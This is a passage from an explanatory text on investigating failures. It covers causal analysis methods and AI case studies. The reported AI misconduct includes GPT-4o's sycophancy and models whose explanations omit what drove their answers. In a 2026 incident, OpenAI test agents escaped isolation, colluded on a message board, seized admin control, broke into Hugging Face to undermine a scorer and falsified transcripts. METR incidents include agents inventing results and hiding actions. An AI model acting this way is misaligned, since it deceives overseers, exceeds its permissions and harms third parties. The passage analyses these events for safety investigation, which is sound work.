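The fourth question could just as well have been why the supplier changed its software, and the chain would then have ended with the supplier's testing. Both chains are true, so the "root cause" depends on who asks the questions. Alan Card, a healthcare safety researcher, criticised the method in *The Problem with "5 Whys"* (2017) for forcing investigators down a single path. A team can let the questions branch, but it then needs a way to organise them.

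### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Analysts start with the failure, called the top event, and work down to the conditions that could produce it. An AND gate joins conditions that must all occur, and an OR gate joins conditions when any one of them is enough. They stop at basic events whose probabilities they can estimate. They then list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event.

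Suppose the top event is that false zeros cause refusals for more than six weeks. This requires false zeros to arrive, the loading software to accept them, the payslip comparison to miss them and the analyst to dismiss the drift alert. If these have probabilities of 10%, 50%, 10% and 20% in a given year, the top event has a probability of

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001,

or once in a thousand years. But the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If there is a 20% chance that nobody is looking after the feed, and all three safeguards then fail together, the probability rises to about 2%, roughly twenty times as high. Engineers can add common causes like this to the tree, but only if they think of them.

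A fault tree also works best when something has broken, but on 1 March every component did what its specification required. The supplier's file met the agreed format, the loading software followed its rules, and the model correctly scored the numbers it received.

### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced an accident model for such cases, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. People, organisations and software act as controllers, which give instructions, receive feedback and rely on a picture of the process they control. If that picture is wrong, a competent controller can take a harmful action even when no part of the system has failed.

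CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies this model to a past event. Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides the work into five parts.

1. Collect the basic facts: the loss, the hazard, the limits the system should have stayed within, and the events.
2. Draw the control structure, including who controls what and what feedback they receive.
3. For each controller, establish what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time.
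4. Look for weaknesses that affected several controllers, such as poor communication or changes that nobody reviewed.
5. Recommend improvements to the control structure.

At the lender, one limit might be that no applicant should be refused because of an unverified income. The analyst who read the April report was a controller whose only feedback on the feed was a single drift figure for all applicants. An investigator using five whys might stop at "the analyst dismissed the alert". One using CAST would go on to ask why the report gave no figures by group and what the analyst had learned to expect in spring.

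CAST takes longer than the other two methods and depends on staff speaking frankly about their mistakes. It gives no probabilities and doesn't rank the causes it finds. A diagram of controls also can't prove that a different report would have changed the analyst's decision.

### Why there may be no single root cause

The physician Richard Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that blaming an accident on a root cause is "fundamentally wrong". Complex systems have many defences, so a serious accident usually takes several small failures, none of which would have caused it alone. In Cook's view, the search for one cause reflects a social need to blame something specific.

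The lender's figures support the first part of this argument. The fault added about eight refusals a day, or 600 by 16 May. A rule that counted zeros would have caught it on the first day and prevented about 590 of them. A payslip comparison on 1 April would have prevented about 350, and a proper response to the 3 April alert would have prevented about 340. These add up to 1,280, more than twice the number of refusals the fault added, so it makes no sense to attribute 40% of the harm to one cause and 60% to another.

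Investigators using CAST respond to the objection by examining why the whole control structure allowed the loss, rather than searching for one root cause. This keeps an organisation from fixing one thing and declaring the matter closed. However, an investigation may produce forty recommendations for a lender that can carry out only five. Since a failure can have several root causes, an investigator can accept Cook's point and still estimate how much harm removing each one would have prevented. The lender can use these estimates to choose among the recommendations.

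### Causes of agent failures

An investigator who draws a control structure for an AI agent can use Ezell and colleagues' list of what to look for inside it. The list, modelled partly on the aviation industry's classification of human error, places cognitive errors closest to the incident, with system and contextual factors further back.

| Category | What it covers | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
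| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and scaffolding, the code that connects the model to users and tools | Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, documentation, change logs, access to the code |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available in a particular use | The user's request, the text the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
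| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution | Written reasoning, responses and actions, which also help to test the other two categories |

"Cognitive" here refers to flaws in the agent's visible behavior and does not imply a human-like mind. For example, a coding assistant asked to add payments to a website may overlook existing code and build a duplicate (observation), or omit recurring charges because it misunderstands what a subscription is (understanding). It may also build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (execution).

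Ezell and colleagues also analyze EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw that let an outsider extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email. The system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the hostile text nor stopped confidential data from leaving. The contextual factor was a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error may have been failing to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or distinguishing them and complying anyway.

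Public advisories don't show which it was, and the right repair depends on the cause. Marking outside text more clearly might help in the first case but would do little in the second. To identify the cause, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's output and any written reasoning. They could then check Microsoft's change log to see whether the repair addressed that cause.

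The categories can overlap. For example, a badly specified training reward is part of the system, but it also encodes the task. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to use whichever label leads to a useful repair, and they acknowledge that the list is incomplete. The framework produces hypotheses that investigators still have to test.

### Testing a causal hypothesis

A causal claim predicts that the outcome will change if the supposed cause changes and everything else stays the same. If c stands for the conditions on the day and c′ for the same conditions without the suspected cause, the effect is

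Y(c′) − Y(c),

where Y is the outcome, such as the number of approvals. Investigators of an air crash can rarely observe both terms, but software can often run twice. If its behaviour is partly random, Y becomes a failure rate and investigators need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 10%, they need about 60 runs under each set of conditions.

Replay runs the original version of the system on the original inputs with one thing changed. The investigator should first replay the case unchanged, because a replay that doesn't reproduce the original outcome can't explain it. Reproducing an agent's run is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each snapshot several times.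 The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference.

A check that compared only the copies would therefore have passed a faulty replay. The experiment doesn't show how often such errors mislead investigators, because it used a fixed program instead of a language model and the differences never changed the final grade.

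Replay can also show where in a long task a failure began. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step that decided on it. An agent might issue a wrong refund at step nine because it misread the policy at step three. Shah's method changes one step, reruns everything after it and compares the outcomes, but Shah validated it only on artificial systems with known causes. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a similar procedure, but when the later steps can't be run, a model predicts what would have happened, which is weaker evidence than an actual run. *ReplayRCA* (2026) points out that a change can repair the outcome without being made at the earliest cause. For example, the lender could restore its approval rates by lowering the cut-off score, but that would not explain the zeros.

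Investigators can swap one component when they suspect a part of the system rather than an input. The lender could run the new income file through the previous model, and the old file through the current one. If approvals fall with the new file under both models, but not with the old file, the model update did not cause the drop. If approvals fall only when the new file is used with the current model, the two interact, and testing each alone would have missed the problem.

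Rolling back to an earlier version is quick and often limits the harm. But a version may include many changes, so a successful rollback shows only that one or more of them caused the problem. If one change out of 100 is at fault, engineers can find it in about seven tests by repeatedly halving the set of possible causes. This method fails if several changes caused the problem together.

The vendor can test whether suspect training data caused the failure by retraining the model without it. Models trained on identical data may still differ by chance, so the vendor should train several with the suspect records and several without. This can cost too much for a large language model. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed estimating each record's effect mathematically instead, but Samyadeep Basu and colleagues later found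 such estimates fragile in deep networks.

### The lender's causal analysis

Suppose the lender's investigators rerun the saved model version on all 5,000 applications from April without changing the data. The model approves 57% of group A and 42% of group B, and every decision matches the original. The investigators then replace each false zero with the income on the applicant's payslip and change nothing else. Approvals return to 60% for group A and 54% for group B, and 240 refusals become approvals.

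To check whether payslip figures are higher than the supplier's for everyone, the investigators also substitute payslip incomes for applicants whose recorded income was already correct. Approvals hardly change, so the false zeros are the immediate cause of the whole fall. The test does not show that all 240 people would have repaid.

If group B had returned only to 48%, the false zeros alone would have explained half of its twelve-point fall, leaving about 60 refusals a month unexplained. The investigators would then have looked for a second cause, such as a model update or a change in the credit bureau's records. They would also have had to restore the income and bureau data together, because an applicant with faults in both might still be refused if only one were corrected.

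The replay can't show why the lender accepted the zeros, so the investigators turn to documents and interviews. They find that the supplier used to leave the field blank when it had no income for someone, and the lender's software then took the figure from the payslip. The new version wrote a zero instead, so the software no longer used the payslip. Validation checked only that the income was a number and not negative. The lender had tested the loading software on old files, in which zeros were rare and genuine. The supplier regarded the change as routine maintenance, and its contract did not require notice.

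The alert on 3 April failed for different reasons. The lender's manual said that a PSI of 0.10 warranted a check but did not specify what to check, and the analyst had seen incomes shift in spring before. The report contained no separate figure for group B, whose index was 0.88. When the same overall value appeared in May, staff took it as confirmation of the seasonal explanation. The unchanged value was closer to evidence against that explanation, since a seasonal effect would normally grow or fade, while a fixed fault produces a steady value.

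The risk register named the head of credit data as the feed's owner, but in practice nobody owned it. When the investigators ask why the monthly payslip comparison never began, they find that the release gate required a completed register entry but no evidence that anyone had carried out the first check, so the committee had approved a safeguard that nobody had started using.

This is the best candidate for a root cause because it could affect every risk in the register. The investigators can't rerun the committee's meeting, but they can test the explanation by examining ten other entries. If nine of the checks are taking place, the gate is probably not the problem, and they should ask what was different about the income data. If most of the checks never started, the lender needs to fix more than the income data feed.

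### OpenAI's sycophancy investigation

AI companies have published a few investigations of their own failures. Because they investigated themselves, outsiders depend on what they chose to disclose.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in an explanation reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

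OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives a more complicated account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, users' stored memories and newer data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

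Before the release, some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. No evaluation at the release stage measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and later described this as "the wrong call". The users' approval was poor evidence because people tend to like flattery. The trial therefore had the same weakness as the training signal it was meant to check.

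The rollback is strong evidence that the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show which of the update's changes were responsible. OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the model with one change removed at a time, but it doesn't report doing so. The company called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had seen stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Its explanation of why it released the update is much better supported, because the people who decided could report what they had seen and why they went ahead.

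### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September, traces the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts | Corrected routing from 4 September |
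| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were distributed among servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change.

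The compiler fault shows how an apparent root cause can hide a deeper one. In December 2024 engineers noticed the dropped words and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision. The following August they corrected this and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. Removing the workaround exposed a deeper fault that it had been masking, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words.

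Anthropic is not equally certain that the deeper fault affected each model. Engineers reproduced the fault with a short program and confirmed that it had affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, they relied on user reports that fitted the pattern. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. The fault was hard to diagnose because it could disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

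Several other things slowed the diagnosis. The symptoms differed between platforms, and Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. Because three faults were active at once, repairing any one of them would have brought only a partial recovery. An investigator who favoured one theory could easily have concluded that the repair had failed or that it had fixed the whole problem.

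### Automatic causal attribution

Investigating one failure by hand can take days, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labeling the failures. They marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

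Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same errors. The best method for identifying the agent responsible showed the model the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the step containing the error went through the log one step at a time and was right only 14.2% of the time. Later results are much better. Who&When has two parts. Logs from automatically generated systems average 9 steps, and those from a hand-crafted system average 29.

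| Study | Logs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of each | Who&When, average | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* | Who&When, generated | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| The same method | Who&When, hand-crafted | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, best of each | Who&When, generated | 66.7% | 52.4% |
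| The same study, best of each | Who&When, hand-crafted | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon* | TracerTraj, a different benchmark | 81.0% | 63.3% |

Liao and colleagues traced how an error passes from one step to the next before identifying the cause. Zheng and colleagues simply prompted newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Their percentages cover only about half of the logs, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. With 28 hand-crafted logs, a score of 39.3% means 11 correct answers, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 24% to 58%. ASCon is a model trained specifically for attribution.

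Incomplete logs cause part of the remaining error. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed, because the logs record what the agents wrote but not what they received. On their own benchmark of 220 failures with complete records, an investigating agent found the right step 17% of the time without the inputs and background information, 30.3% with them, and 33.3% when it could also rerun the system.

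Researchers also disagree about which step counts as the root cause. Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues attribute it to a later step if an agent there was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. In the lender's case, the root cause would be the supplier's zero under the first rule and the missing payslip comparison under the second. The second rule mixes causation with responsibility, since it depends on who was supposed to check. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replaces the single label with the differing judgments of several annotators.

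Results are much worse when a failure may have several root causes. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on 50 failures of agents that help run wireless networks. The method found 36% of the root causes on average, and only about 20% of the steps it flagged were root causes. Using more capable underlying models did not clearly improve the results.

A tool that finds the right step half the time is useful for deciding where to look first, if someone then tests its answer by replay. It may be more reliable across many failures than for any single one. In the hand-crafted logs, all three methods from Zhang and colleagues correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures, even though they were often wrong about individual cases. A developer could use such a count to decide which agent to improve, but it would not establish why a particular customer lost money.

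### A model's own explanation

When a language model is asked to explain a failure afterwards, it generates a plausible account from the text it is given, usually without any record of the calculations that produced the original answer. Reasoning written before the answer is better evidence, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

A model's explanation of its answer can leave out what caused it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints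 into questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the failing step in the Who&When logs from the internal activations of small models reading them. With one model, the classifier identified the failing step in 44% of the generated logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 21% of the time. The comparison favours the classifier, because it was trained on labelled examples and the model was not. The result still suggests that a model's answer can leave out relevant information that its activations contain.

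Even an accurate explanation of a model's decision may not identify the root cause of a failure. The lender's refusal letters could truthfully have given low income as the reason, because the model did rely on the income field. The applicant who complained on 15 May attached payslips, which let the analyst check the recorded income against evidence from outside the system.

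## Who investigates, and with what access

An investigation's findings depend on who runs it and what they are allowed to see, as well as on its methods. The lender's investigators could rerun the credit model because they had the applications, the payslips and a saved copy of the model. They had less power over the payroll-data supplier, which explained its software change voluntarily. They also answered to a risk committee that had approved a safeguard nobody had started using.

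| Investigator | Independence | Access | Powers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | Low: staff may be examining their own work or their manager's | The widest and fastest, except for suppliers' records | Can stop or change the system if managers agree | The company decides |
| The board or its risk committee | Higher, unless it approved the system | Anything it knows to ask for, but staff must find it | Can overrule or replace managers | The board decides, often on lawyers' advice |
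| Invited outsiders | Depends on the agreement, and on how much they want another invitation | Whatever the agreement allows | None | Usually after the company's review |
| A public authority | High | Whatever the law lets it demand, if its staff know what to ask for | Can compel evidence, and sometimes order changes or fines | The authority decides, within confidentiality law |

The lender could reasonably leave the technical work to its own analysts, who know the data. But internal audit, which did not approve the model, should investigate why the committee accepted an untested safeguard.

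### Investigation without punishment

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual model for a public investigator. It is an independent federal agency that investigates aviation accidents and selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It can subpoena evidence, but it can't fine anyone or write regulations. It publishes a report with a "probable cause" and recommendations. US law bars litigants from using the report in a lawsuit for damages, though they may use the underlying facts. Separating the investigation from penalties and lawsuits in this way gives witnesses less reason to withhold information.

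The board still needs the companies' technical knowledge, so it admits manufacturers and operators as "parties". Their engineers help collect facts but don't decide the cause. Parties need the board's approval to release information about the inquiry. In April 2018 the board removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash in California for publishing details early, although Tesla said it had withdrawn. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study the board commissioned, warned that parties who expect lawsuits have an interest in steering an investigation.

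The board also investigated the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. It published preliminary facts after about two months and its conclusions in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also kept the manufacturer's emergency braking disabled whenever its own software was driving.

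The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash in Arizona was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its drivers and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The board made six non-binding recommendations, one to Uber and the others to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona and an association of motor vehicle administrators. An internal Uber inquiry would have had little standing to criticise the state, and the criminal court had only to decide whether the driver was guilty.

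### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

No body like the NTSB exists for AI, so the company that caused the most closely studied AI incident of 2026 also investigated it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human attacker directed them. OpenAI's technical report describes the sequence of events.

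| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and take it offline |
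| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion, and it informs Hugging Face |
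| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Hugging Face therefore noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Eight weeks had passed since an OpenAI team first saw agents using a message board. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of that communication in early July, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The people who received these warnings dealt with each one separately, as happened with the lender's two drift alerts.

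### Two reports on one incident

OpenAI published its account on 26 August. On the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an analysis OpenAI had asked them to carry out. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside analysis was 91.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This supports OpenAI's explanation, but agents also joined the board more often when they had more time to work,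 so the effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate.

OpenAI also examined the main model's training and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems outside its task. Both behaviors became more common over the training runs OpenAI examined. OpenAI's product safeguards were switched off during the test because it was meant to measure the models' full ability.

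The outside investigators focused on what the agents did and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents that went there to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. Cotra, quoted by Platformer, explained that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted information about the scorer so that they could undermine it. The difference matters for the repair, because hiding the answers better would not remove the motive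 to undermine the scorer.

The reports also give different impressions of how reliable the transcripts are. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The outsiders found that agents had deliberately falsified small parts of the record in more than 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always in small and obvious tests. The two statements may refer to different records, but someone who read only OpenAI's report would have more confidence in the transcripts.

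### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's plan has four parts:

- stronger isolation of its research systems, with several independent barriers
- automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions during training and tests, with the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes
- more training against cheating and unauthorised access, with thresholds for intervening during a training run
- a central process for incidents of this kind, which defines what staff must escalate and who may stop a test.

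OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI built the current system after learning what had happened. Staff did receive an alert on 27 June but let the test continue, so giving them clearer authority to stop a test may matter as much as alerting them sooner.

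OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of its foundation's board oversee this work. OpenAI's report mentions their review only briefly, without giving the committee's conclusions. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that can let a US company keep an expert's work confidential.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

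METR and Redwood sent three people, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The agreement set these limits:

- OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from its last week. This left out the activity in May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
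- The inquiry covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last of these.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.
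- The investigators could not run the internal model that did most of the work. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Wijk and colleagues also report limits to their investigation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made errors that the humans did not catch for some time.

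They also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this conflict affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, say that OpenAI redacted nothing important beyond what they describe, and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

Critics disagreed. According to Fortune (2026), the policy analyst Peter Wildeford said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Others argued that the inquiry was not independent, because any future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI controlled what the investigators could publish, the reverse of a crash inquiry under the NTSB's rules, where the investigator controls what the company may publish.

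The critics are right about the choice of questions, but the answers still contain facts that OpenAI's report lacks, including the agents' interest in the scorer and the extent of the falsified records. The outsiders also checked whether the data they received was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the action that had written each one, and concluded that they had somewhat more than 90% of the agents' activity there. With a sample of 100, that estimate has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The check could detect transcripts missing from the agreed week, but it could not show whether the week itself was badly chosen.

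The findings improved as the investigators got more access. OpenAI first gave the outsiders about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method would tend to miss agents that used the board for something else. After the outsiders objected, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. The outsiders learned only on their third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of a leading agent. The inquiry was originally planned to last two days, and if it had ended then, the published findings would have included that mistake.

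### METR's proposal

In July, METR proposed that developers log every case in which an agent acts against the intentions of its users or developers, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal.

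The proposal drew on earlier evidence that such behaviour occurred at more than one company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some left their test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, while others invented results or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents show a range of behaviour, but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many agent runs they came from.

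METR's questions fall into two groups. The first covers what happened: the models, the conditions, the active safeguards, the agents' reasoning, and any deception or collusion. It also covers whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers the root cause: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned repairs would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation.

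| What METR proposed | What the inquiry at OpenAI had |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Establish whether the agents would have done worse | Out of scope |
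| Judge whether the planned repairs address the causes | Out of scope |

METR would also like investigators to be able to retrain a model without part of its data. Only OpenAI examined the training, so the explanation of where the behaviour came from rests on the company's account alone, even though a developer has the most to lose on this question.

Investigators can't replay an agent's decisions without the model that made them. OpenAI had a good reason to lock away a model that had just broken into another company, but a developer could keep such a model on a machine with no network connection and let investigators run it there under supervision.

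### Anthropic's fourth intrusion

Anthropic's own search had found three similar incidents by 30 July. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, in which an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model had entered a third party's system. The original search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them while assembling material to share with METR, so the request for evidence exposed the gap before METR had reported anything.

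Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, or 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the four known intrusions again and no others as severe. The wider search is much better evidence than the first, but it relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four intrusions by early December.

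Two other METR reviews of Anthropic had very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The reviewers had far more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

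Investigators with wider access may therefore publish less that the public can check. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Every outside investigator should insist on that right, because without it readers can't tell whether a report lacks detail because the investigation was limited or because the developer removed material.

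Cotra (2026), one of the investigators at OpenAI, explains in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, why a trusted reviewer's verdict is not enough. Other researchers need to see the evidence behind a judgment because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can give a short opinion because they check standardised accounts against agreed rules, but AI developers don't yet make claims in a standardised form.

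Outside researchers might also learn more if they were present before anything went wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It recommends evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo is moving into this role itself, so it stands to benefit if companies adopt the idea. Evaluators who work closely with a company's staff for years may also become less willing to criticise them.

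### The Senate and the Commission

Public bodies began asking their own questions in September. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (midian182) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive 16 questions, due by 1 October. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately. A letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), with the same deadline as his, asks OpenAI whether it restricted what METR and Redwood could see.

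On 30 September METR's president testified before the subcommittee that Hawley chairs. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers the intrusion, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. Senate committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, a power METR lacked at OpenAI. But each senator has only a few minutes for questions at a hearing, and senators will not read a thousand transcripts. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies the underlying problem as serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent risk of catastrophe.

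The European Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. The requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. In November the Commission asked for more information, including on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes.

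These requests have not yet produced a finding. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

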